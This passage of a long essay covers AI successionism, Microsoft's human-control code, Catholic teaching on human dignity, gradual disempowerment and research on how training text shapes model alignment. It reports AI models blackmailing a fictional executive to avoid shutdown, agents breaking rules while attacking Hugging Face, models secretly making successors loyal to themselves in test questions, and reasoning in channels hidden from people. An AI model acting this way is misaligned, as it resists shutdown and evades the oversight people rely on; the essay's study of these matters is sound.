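The charge has some force against permanent servitude. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in a lecture that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. If such systems have interests of their own, he may be right, and Isaac Asimov's obedient robots raise the same worry. But freed slaves' claim to liberty, and perhaps to compensation, did not entitle them to replace everyone else. People could also avoid the wrong, without loss to any existing being, by not making minds that would need to be free.

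### Why the belief appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit asks why successionism spreads, setting aside whether it is true. He thinks ideas often spread because they relieve a conflict between other beliefs. Many people who build AI know the argument that much more powerful minds might escape human control. They are working to create such minds anyway, and they want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that machines will outdo them at what they are proudest of, and afraid of extinction and of ending up on the wrong side of history. And they have learned from the past few centuries that new technology usually makes life better.

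To be rid of all this discomfort, people would have to believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism lets them believe this by making the feared outcome the goal. Kulveit thinks that people assemble it from ideas already in circulation, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, and Moravec's idea of "mind children". Other beliefs relieve the same discomfort, including the belief that it is better for responsible people to build dangerous AI first, and he thinks these are more common.

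One commenter replied that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who warn of AI disaster, since they too get to be heroes in a great drama. Kulveit, who had put his counter-arguments in an appendix, answered that he had some similar worries about what he called the "doom memeplex", and conceded that he should have used several examples.

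The commenter is right that the explanation does not refute successionism, since a person can believe something because it is comforting and still be correct. Kulveit's account can be tested, however. He says that the discomfort grows as powerful AI gets nearer and as people get closer to those building it. If so, successionism should be more common among engineers at the leading companies than among equally well-informed scientists elsewhere, and it should have become more common since about 2020. Nobody seems to have checked. Moravec doesn't fit the account well, because he held the view when the machines were decades away and he had little to feel guilty about.

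### Torres and the TESCREAL label

Émile Torres thinks that open successionists are only the visible part of a much larger group in Silicon Valley. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* divides the dispute into two sides and puts Moravec and Sutton on the posthuman one. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named the wider group TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were transhumanists of the 1990s who wanted unlimited growth, cosmists want to spread mind through space, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. The rationalists here are the community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. Gebru and Torres argued that all seven descend from twentieth-century eugenics and that together they drive the race to build superhuman AI.

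Some of the history supports them. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson all posted to the same extropian mailing list in the 1990s.

Critics object mainly to treating the seven philosophies as one. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for a transhumanist institute, called the label a left-wing conspiracy theory that joins philosophies with incompatible principles. The writer Ozy Brennan complained in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat people who disagree with one another as a single movement and mistake thought experiments for policies. The critics' best evidence is the dispute over AI. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence because he expects it to kill everyone, Kurzweil eagerly awaits it, and Verdon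 regards people like Yudkowsky as the enemy. The label does not explain the AI race very well, because it covers both the people trying to stop the race and the people taking part in it.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer and philosopher in Belgrade, defends transhumanism on grounds that make Torres's charge look odd. In a 2016 paper, he and the philosopher Vojin Rakić proposed that people should use biology to make themselves morally better, so that humanity would be less likely to destroy itself. They insisted that this be voluntary, because a state that forced people to improve would already be harming them gravely. This condition matters because coercion was what made eugenics monstrous.

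Torres could answer that the enhanced people would still leave ordinary humans behind, whatever their makers intended. That is a fair objection to Ćirković, but it does not show that he and Sutton want the same thing.

### Musk from 2015 to 2026

Musk has moved close to Page's side of their quarrel. In an April 2025 post quoted by Arena Magazine, he repeated his 2014 warning about the bootloader but left out the word "unfortunately".

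By July 2026 he was telling *The Economist* that nobody could realistically stop AI, and that it was better to keep building it and hope for abundance, Teslarati reported. He also said that nobody should press a stop button even if one existed, according to Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı*. Sutton's argument from inevitability therefore can't be his real reason, since a stop button would make AI avoidable. He must think the gamble is worth taking. About eight billion people are alive, so even a 10 percent risk of extinction, the low end of his estimate, means an expected 800 million deaths, and few of the people at risk have agreed to the bet.

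In October Elon Musk called humanity's role as the biological bootloader for machine intelligence a success. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that he had recast his old warning while still expressing concern about safety. Mother Jones asked his company xAI whether successionism was its policy and got no immediate reply.

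In the *Tablet* interview in December, Musk repeated that people may be only a boot program but said he was still on humanity's team, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He hoped that a superintelligence would watch over people, and suggested giving AI the goal of maximising humanity's collective freedom of action. These views separate him from the successionists, who accept a future without people.

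These statements may be more consistent than they look. Musk says his companies exist to expand consciousness, and he expects machine intelligence eventually to be millions of times greater than biological intelligence. If the machines are conscious and only the total amount of consciousness matters, losing every human being would reduce that total by less than a millionth. Someone who measures success that way can sincerely like people and still call their disappearance a success. Musk's loyalty to the human team would have to be a separate commitment from expanding consciousness, and he has not said which he would put first if the two conflicted.

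### How many people hold the view

Nobody has good figures on how many AI professionals hold successionist views. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch wrote in 2023 that more than five percent of the AI professionals he had discussed human extinction with had argued that it would be morally acceptable for AI to cause it, and about another five percent had argued that this would be good. He was relying on his memory of private conversations with people willing to discuss extinction with someone known for worrying about it, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

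Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* attributes the *Wall Street Journal* essay to David A. Price. Jaron Lanier, who had attacked "cybernetic totalism" in 2000, told Price that few people hold such beliefs but that some of them have great influence. The claim in Landymore's headline can't be checked because it is about secret hopes, and Sutton and Faggella have been open about their views. A *Wired* reporter counted roughly a hundred guests at an earlier "worthy successor" event in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, but people also go to such events out of curiosity or alarm.

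Even a small number of successionists could matter. In an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun argued that because so few people can build the most advanced AI, their personal beliefs may affect decisions for a whole civilisation. She was troubled that prominent people cannot agree that humans should stay in control. A useful survey would have to ask AI developers separately whether they expect machines to take over, whether they would accept it, and whether they would accept it if people died as a result. Sutton expects machines to take over, but it is hard to tell, even from several long interviews, whether he would accept it if people died as a result.

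## Humanist superintelligence and Magnifica Humanitas: two recent cases for keeping humans in charge

Two prominent figures have recently argued that people can and should stay in charge of machines, whereas successionists often defend handing the future to machines by saying that nobody could keep people in charge. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company would build a superintelligence that always serves people. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or letter setting out Catholic teaching. Suleyman bases his case on people being able to control the machines, while Leo bases his on human dignity, which he thinks people have however capable machines become.

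### What Suleyman proposes to build

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, defined his goal as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". He wanted to limit each system to a particular problem, such as medicine or energy, instead of building systems to beat people at everything. He also wanted to limit their autonomy. Every company and government that had a system that kept improving itself would have to keep containing it forever, and Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met could say reassuringly how to do this.

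Suleyman's best example is medical diagnosis. A Microsoft system solved 85 percent of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors solved about 20 percent, though the comparison favors the machine because the doctors had to work without colleagues or search engines. He has in mind a program that could be far better than any doctor at diagnosis and still be unable to run a company. It would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and it would be safer largely because it is narrow. His other examples include an AI companion for everyone, which is hard to see as limited to a single field because it would have to discuss people's jobs, homework and worries.

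Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, also reported his view that people must be able to control AI models in language they understand, even if this makes the models somewhat less capable. Models calculate with long lists of numbers and turn the results into words. Two models could exchange the numbers directly, or one could reason in them without writing anything down, and this might well work better than using words. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, though a model may use only a small part of that capacity.

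Giving up that faster channel would be a real sacrifice, but a useful one. METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face largely because the agents had written down their reasoning. But written reasoning does not guarantee control, since it can be incomplete and, as Wiener warned, people may understand it too late.

On the day Suleyman published his essay, Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* quoted him as saying that future gains would come from "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve AI systems, and that Microsoft was pursuing it and should be. His essay gives this same process as the reason containment is so hard. Human approval of every new version, a safeguard he could offer in response, would mean little if people could not understand what had changed.

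Microsoft also had commercial reasons for the announcement. Its earlier agreement with OpenAI had barred it from trying to build human-level AI and had capped the size of its models, according to Fortune (2025), so it was joining the race late. Albergotti thought Suleyman's concern about safety was genuine but pointed out that business customers want reliable software more than superintelligence. Microsoft has therefore not yet had to choose between keeping its limits and keeping customers who prefer a less restricted rival.

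### From the essay to a code of conduct

In June, Suleyman (2026) announced seven models in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. A healthcare model that Microsoft is building with the Mayo Clinic, which will own it, fits the promise of narrow scope well. But the main new model, MAI-Thinking-1, is a general reasoning system, and Suleyman expected the computing used to train the most advanced models to grow a thousandfold in three years. He repeats that AI systems must remain tools under human control, but says much less about keeping them to one field.

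In September Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models and opened it to public comment for six weeks. The code overrides instructions from the operator (the business that deploys a model), which in turn override the user's, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). No operator or user can switch off the rules on human control. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that a model must let people interrupt, correct or shut it down, and must fail a task if it can finish only by breaking a rule. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke rules to finish a task when they attacked Hugging Face.

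The sacrifice that Suleyman described to Albergotti is now a rule. Microsoft's models may not communicate in ways that ordinary people can't understand, either in their own reasoning or with other AI systems, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Microsoft has also begun testing for 15 kinds of behaviour. In one test, someone tells a model to stop partway through a file transfer. The model should stop without moving back the files it has already transferred, because nobody asked it to.

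So far these are plans. At publication, Microsoft had not trained any of its models on the draft, and it intended the revised version to guide development from 2027.

The code also states that the models are not conscious and must not claim to be. Anthropic, by contrast, tells its model Claude that the company is unsure whether Claude's interests matter morally. Suleyman attacked this in an essay quoted in CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*, arguing that a machine more capable than all of humanity would be hard enough to control, and that one that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. Yet Microsoft admits that the science of AI consciousness is "far from settled", as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The code's flat denial therefore goes further than the evidence, and Microsoft makes it because machines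 that claim rights would be harder to contain.

Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reported in November that Suleyman would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious. But a model that Microsoft had trained to deny having feelings would deny them whether or not it had any, so the company would have to look for consciousness in some other way. Even without that training, today's models' statements about themselves are poor evidence, because the models learned from human writing.

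### Leo XIV on human limits

Leo XIV signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In that 1891 letter, Pope Leo XIII defended factory workers against employers who treated them as tools. The new encyclical contrasts two building projects from the Bible, the Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem. A summary by the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development presents the contrast as a choice between letting technical progress direct society and using it for the good of people.

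In his discussion of transhumanism and posthumanism, Leo praises human beings as they are. Fernandez (2026), the cardinal who heads the Vatican's doctrine office, went through this part of the letter at its launch. Leo names Marie Curie, Mother Teresa and others who made history "more human", then martyrs such as Maximilian Kolbe and the "martyrs of everyday life", among them parents and nurses. He concludes that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be replaced or surpassed.

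His examples help explain why he includes the wounds. Kolbe, a Polish friar, volunteered to die in place of another prisoner at Auschwitz, and the offer would have meant little if he had kept a safe copy of his mind. Nurses look after people who fall ill and can't manage alone. On this view, much of what people admire in one another is a response to mortality and dependence, so these are more than faults that better engineering might remove. Someone uploaded by Moravec's robot surgeon would suffer less but also have less to give up for anyone else.

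This argument seems to count against medicine too. Nobody thinks illness should go untreated because it gives nurses a chance to be kind. The Catholic Church runs thousands of hospitals, and Curie herself took X-ray machines to the front in the First World War. Leo therefore needs a distinction between healing people and trying to abolish the human condition. The International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, dated March 2026, offers one in its section on shaping one's identity "starting from the body given".

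A vaccine works with the body a person is given, while mind uploading discards it. The distinction is less helpful for a drug that doubled the human lifespan, which would work with that body but still remove one of its limits.

Leo also wants people to "disarm" AI. He probably means more than keeping it out of weapons, because in his first speech as pope, in May 2025, he wished the world a peace that was "unarmed and disarming". In that wider sense, disarming AI would mean no longer building it to dominate others, so companies would also have to stop racing to beat their rivals to superintelligence.

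### Where control and dignity come apart

Suppose a warehouse uses an AI system to time its workers' breaks and dismiss the slowest tenth every month. The system does what the managers ask, gives its reasons in plain English and stops when they tell it to. People fully control it, but it treats the workers as replaceable parts, which both Leos object to. Microsoft's code ranks the wishes of the company, the operator and the user, and the workers are none of these. The code forbids some serious harms to outsiders, such as unlawful surveillance, but it might allow a way of managing people that is unpleasant but legal.

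An appeal to dignity has the opposite weakness, because it condemns the warehouse but gives an engineer no way to switch off a machine that resists. Leo's reason for human dignity is also religious, based on the Catholic belief that God made people in his own image. People who don't share that belief can still agree that a person's worth does not depend on being useful, but they need another reason. The principle matters here because it contradicts Moravec's advice to bow out. Suleyman mostly asserts that humans matter more than AI and concentrates on how to keep control.

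### Altman in 2017 and 2026

Sam Altman spoke of merging with machines in 2017, but in May 2026 he spoke of tools that "augment and elevate people." A few days earlier, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) had promised that AI would give people more capability and agency.

Altman has changed his mind about jobs. AI has eliminated fewer office jobs than he expected, and eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* quotes him as saying that his intuitions "were just off". In Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*, he says he underestimated how uneven the models would be, doing some things extremely well but supervising long, complex tasks badly. This weakness may not last, because OpenAI's planned automated researcher would need to be good at such tasks.

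He has shown much less sign of changing his mind about the merge. In a 2025 post quoted by The Nation, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", and in January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company he co-founded to connect brains to computers. In March he predicted that presidents, chief executives and top scientists would become unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI, according to Fortune (2026). He had counted dependence on phones as the start of the merge, so a president who could not govern without AI would be much further into it.

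The two statements do not conflict. In 2017 he wanted to avoid people being replaced, and he saw merging as a way to raise them to the level of the machines. "Elevate" could describe the same plan in less worrying terms. On the evidence so far, he has changed his view of jobs but only his wording about the rest.

### Vallor on what there is to protect

The philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh wants people to keep control of AI, but her work raises a difficulty for anyone who defends humanity as it is. In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), she takes up the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have no fixed blueprint and have to make themselves. Writing, spectacles and contraception all changed how people live, and someone from the Stone Age might not have recognised the result as a proper human life. If humans do make themselves, it is unclear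 what Leo is protecting when he says that humanity must not be surpassed. It also becomes harder to answer Kurzweil, who regards merging with machines as a human thing to do.

Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argued that calling machines "superhuman" devalues human agency, because it treats a person as nothing more than a slow problem-solver. At a conference in 2023 she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns about losing control of such machines, how a system without empathy or conscious reflection could be more than human merely by solving problems faster. Her objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't reduce the danger, since a machine could outplan people without being more than human in any sense she cares about. She agreed with Bengio that powerful AI needs much better governance.

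If people make themselves, their power to decide what to become is what needs protecting. The Vatican's International Theological Commission partly agrees, describing personal identity as "a gift and a task", and differs from Ortega mainly in calling it a gift. Suleyman doesn't need a fixed idea of what people should become either, as long as they keep giving the orders. But Microsoft does want its models to support "human flourishing", and has asked the public whether that idea is concrete enough to test. A precise definition would be easier to test, but it would also let one company's idea of flourishing influence millions of conversations.

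Vallor's point therefore refutes the case for keeping human beings exactly as they are now, but not the case for protecting human choice. Choice is harder to protect than the body because people can lose it without anyone taking it from them.

### Losing influence without a revolt

In the January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues described how this might happen. They argued that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, competition will push people out of one role after another, and the institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

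In a hypothetical country, half the freight business belongs to companies whose managers approve every contract, and half to companies whose AI agents agree contracts among themselves. The agents are obedient, and their owners can switch them off at any time. But the agents are faster and cheaper than human managers, so each year the automated companies' business grows by 20 percent relative to that of the others. The companies with human managers have 14 percent of the market after ten years and less than 3 percent after twenty.

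An owner who then wants people back in charge can switch off his agents, but his customers will go to a rival. Drivers and clerks once had influence because they could stop deliveries by going on strike, and now they can't. If the same thing happens in other industries, the government will collect most of its taxes from automated companies instead of wages, and ministers will worry more about losing a company than the goodwill of people without jobs. People can still vote, but the parties may rely on those companies for money and on their AI for advice, all without any machine having disobeyed anyone.

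This is a problem for Suleyman because every agent in the example could satisfy Microsoft's rules on human control, as well as Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that defer to people. Nobody controls the competition between owners, even though each owner controls his own agents. Suleyman recognised part of the problem when he wrote that less safe systems might develop faster, and he called for companies and governments to coordinate.

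The argument has some historical support. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens, and many of them are dictatorships. But Norway, a rich oil producer, was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Pensioners also have a lot of political influence, although few of them work. People can apparently keep power they no longer earn through labour if strong institutions already protect it.

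Laws can also limit what competition pushes companies to do. A freight company could save money by making its drivers work through the night, but many countries limit driving hours for every company, so none can legally gain an advantage by overworking its drivers. A law could similarly require a person to approve large contracts. It would have to be passed before the government depended on the automated companies, and the person would need enough time and knowledge to refuse. Otherwise she would be like the operators Licklider described in 1960, whom designers kept on for the jobs they had failed to automate.

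### Teslo on the good outcome

Some people would give up their influence deliberately. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large companies. He expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, which he didn't prefer but thought much better than everyone dying. Teslo, a writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that many people there regarded such a "handover" as one of the better outcomes.

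Teslo objects that even if all went well, people would be comfortable residents of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She can't see what democracy would mean there, how people would still be useful to one another, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She reads the blogger Scott Alexander as willing to let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She doubts that they could ever establish this.

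A defender of handover can reply that most people decide very little now. Few choose their country's laws or the kind of work available in their town, and many would give up a vote to cure their child's cancer. An AI that cared about people would also know that they like to run their own lives, and could leave them plenty to decide.

That answers the fear of an empty life well, but it answers the complaint about power less well. If the AI leaves people free only because it chooses to, they have the freedom of a slave whose master is kind, which lasts only as long as the master's goodwill. Voters, by contrast, can remove a government without its permission. Alexander's AI might be so reliable that this difference never mattered in practice, but if people were wrong about its reliability, they would have no way to take their power back. It also isn't obvious that curing cancer requires a handover,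 since Suleyman's medical system is meant to provide such benefits without one.

### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Bengio, Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition, though Albergotti described it as an "all-out ban". Scientists would have to agree broadly that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public would have to strongly support developing it.

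The second condition answers Teslo's question about consent, at least in principle. The first is awkward for Suleyman, who wrote two weeks later that no developer or safety researcher had given him a reassuring answer about containment. By his own account, then, scientists have no such agreement. He could accept the prohibition and still build a system that only diagnoses illnesses, since the statement concerns machines that outperform people at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would be harder to reconcile with a general system that improves itself.

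Opponents of a prohibition usually say that some other country would go ahead. I. J. Good feared this in 1998, and the Soviet germ-weapons programme shows that governments do cheat. Inspectors would find AI data centres much more easily than germ laboratories, because those that train the largest models use as much electricity as a city. This advantage would shrink, however. If the computing needed to reach a given standard keeps halving every eight months, a size limit that works today would have to fall to an eighth of its current level in two years.

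A prohibition would also do nothing about the freight companies, since none of their agents needs to be superintelligent.

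## What stories of hostile machines do to public opinion and to AI models

The statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would not be lifted without strong public support. Stories may partly shape what the public thinks of such machines, since far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read Bostrom. Stories may also affect the machines themselves, because AI companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text, including tales of computers that turn on people. Researchers have tested the effect on machines with experiments, but they have mostly studied the effect on people with surveys, which are much worse at finding causes.

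### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two researchers at Cambridge, looked at 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a parallel fear:

- *Immortality*: AI lets people live much longer. The fear is *inhumanity*, or losing one's identity along the way.
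- *Ease*: nobody has to work. The fear is *obsolescence*, or becoming redundant.
- *Gratification*: AI fulfils people's desires. The fear is *alienation*, in which people no longer need one another.
- *Dominance*: AI gives its owners power over others. The fear is *uprising*, in which it turns on them.

In each pair, the hope turns into the fear when people lose control of the machines. A robot army, for example, protects a country while it obeys orders and threatens the country once it disobeys. The scheme fits the writers in this history fairly well. Moravec's long retirement brings ease and then obsolescence, and Kurzweil's merger offers immortality at the risk of inhumanity. But a collection of 300 works can show only which ideas recur, not how many people believe them.

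Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots* (2019) reported a survey of 1,078 British adults, drawn from an online panel run for the BBC and weighted to match the population. The survey predates ChatGPT. People who had heard of AI read one statement for each hope and fear, said whether they had come across the idea before, and rated their feelings about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

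| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% |

Two of the supposed hopes, AI as a perfect friend and AI that strengthens the country's military, worried more people than they excited. Cave and colleagues suggest that people recognised the fear paired with each hope despite the cheerful wording.

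The figures for uprising come from people's ratings of the statement that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". About 30 percent thought this likely and 16 percent unlikely. The statement doesn't mention hatred or rebellion, so people were judging the displacement view, and their answers don't show that they expected the machines to be hostile.

### Stories or news

The survey asked whether people had heard each idea "in the media or in conversation", so it can't show whether an idea came from a film or a newspaper article. When an open question asked people to describe AI in their own words, only 14 of the 622 who did so mentioned fiction. Six of those named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title is the phrase they had just been asked to explain, and two named *The Terminator*. A quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots, which are much more common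 in films about AI than in real AI systems. People may well absorb an idea from a film and forget where they got it.

Newspapers have also long spread the fear. Oxford University Press (2018) describes British press reports from the 1940s, when Turing was working on early computers, which warned that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products" or end up as button-pushers serving an aristocracy of machine minds. One newspaper described a pilot model of Turing's computer as nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. These reports appeared almost forty years before *The Terminator*, although the journalists could have seen *R.U.R.* or a film of *Frankenstein*.

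To separate the two influences, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read a story, a news report with the same content, or neither. Martina Mara and Markus Appel published a small field experiment close to this in 2015. Before meeting a humanlike robot, 75 people read a science fiction story, a factual leaflet about the robot, or nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie than the other two groups did. So fiction can change how people react to a machine when plain information does not. But the experiment measured eeriness in a single meeting and used a leaflet instead of a news report, so it is weak evidence on whether a lifetime of stories about killer robots makes people fear superintelligence.

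The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that as more people used and understood AI, a growing share expected it to harm society, and "scary" remained one of the words they commonly used to describe it. Films alone are a poor explanation for this change, since ordinary use of chatbots might then be expected to calm the fear. News coverage of AI also grew over the same period, so experience with AI may not be the reason for the change.

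### What people say about superintelligence and conscious machines

In a 2016 British Science Association poll, 36 percent of the British public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival (Robohub, *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings*, 2016). In a YouGov poll in mid-2025, 43 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The countries and questions differ, so the two figures don't establish a trend, but the 2016 poll shows that the worry was common well before AI could hold a conversation.

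The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. About 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and combining "not yet" with "never" makes the opposition look more uniform than it is. Still, the result falls far short of the strong public support for development that the institute's statement requires.

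In a survey published in 2025, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked separately about conscious machines. The typical member of the American public gave a 30 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the typical AI researcher gave 25 percent. Despite its exposure to films, the public was close to the experts on this question.

For many people, the economy is a more immediate worry. In a British poll reported in the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 39 percent saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 percent as an opportunity. In the earlier survey, obsolescence was the best-known idea and tied for the most worrying.

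### Is the fear Western?

Cave and Dihal drew their categories from English-language Western works, so we can't tell from them whether other cultures have the same fears. The usual claim is that Japan doesn't, because in Shinto both objects and people have spirit, and because Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, Osamu Tezuka's heroic comic-book robot, while Western children grew up with Frankenstein's monster. Cave and colleagues mention evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having an AI as a friend.

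Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested the claim in 2007 by giving 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire about robots. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype would suggest, and the Americans were the most positive. About half the participants came from online communities for owners of Sony's robot dog, so they were hardly typical of their countries.

The contrast between the stories is also weaker than it sounds. In Tezuka's story, Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a dead son, is disappointed that he doesn't grow, and sells him to a circus. Victor Frankenstein treats his creature in much the same way, though Astro Boy, unlike the creature, doesn't take revenge.

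South Korea fits the claim better than Japan does. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with half of Americans. But concern was about as high in Brazil as in the United States. The survey also asked about daily life rather than machines taking over, and someone might enjoy a robot companion and still not want robots to govern.

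### Training a model on good and bad examples

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. When someone tells it that it is an AI assistant, it predicts what an AI assistant would do, based partly on the many portrayals of AIs in its training text. If most of those AIs lie and seize power, the model may do the same. It could do this without consciousness or ill will.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each version was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed general discussion of AI and passages about hostile non-human minds such as HAL, together about 9 percent of the text, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. The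 other two used the ordinary text plus about one percent of extra documents written by other AI models. These documents described AIs misbehaving for one version and behaving well for the other.

The researchers scored the models on 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad choice. In one, a model designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The bad choices were tempting because they served Bostrom's intermediate goals, such as survival and resources. A model's score was the percentage of questions on which it picked the bad choice. About two thirds of the questions were based on articles and similar sources, and the extra documents described situations like those in these questions. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

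| What the model read | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. The effect also appeared on the textbook questions, so the model had not just memorised answers. But the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, and a model might do well on either set by learning which answer sounds more responsible.

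The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50 percent. The 51 percent in the third row is therefore about what guessing would produce, and on the textbook questions the bad examples made no difference. The second row is better evidence, because removing the discussion of AI reduced bad choices. But the removed text included news and safety research as well as science fiction, and the extra documents mixed film plots with invented news and research papers. Like the British survey, the experiment can't separate the effect of stories from the effect of other writing.

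### What survives later training

After this first stage, companies train a model further on conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same further training, then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The version trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the one with good examples. The version trained on text about misbehaving AIs now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model may have to learn what bad behaviour looks like before later training can teach it to avoid it. But in other runs, which added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage, some of the harm lasted.

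These models were tiny by current standards and could only choose between two written options, not carry out a plan. The researchers trained each version only once because each run was expensive, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

OpenAI tried the method on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. According to *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misbehaving AIs made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the company trained the model to reason.

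Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effect of good examples can be fragile too. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs, and had a model read 190 million tokens describing clerks who follow a fair charter instead of choosing the cheapest crew. Then they trained it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. In later tests where the charter favoured a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the training assignments to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, that figure fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

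That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make AI safe with uplifting stories, but it should reassure people who worry about *The Terminator*. In the same experiment, models that had read about profit-seeking clerks lost their preference about as easily: their share of profit-seeking choices fell from 92 to 46 percent. If later training can undo the effect of stories about good clerks, it can probably undo much of the effect of stories about killer robots, provided the developers train for the right situations.

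### Anthropic and the blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude and other companies' models read a fictional company's emails and learned that a man who was about to shut them down was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him. Anthropic later said it believed the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

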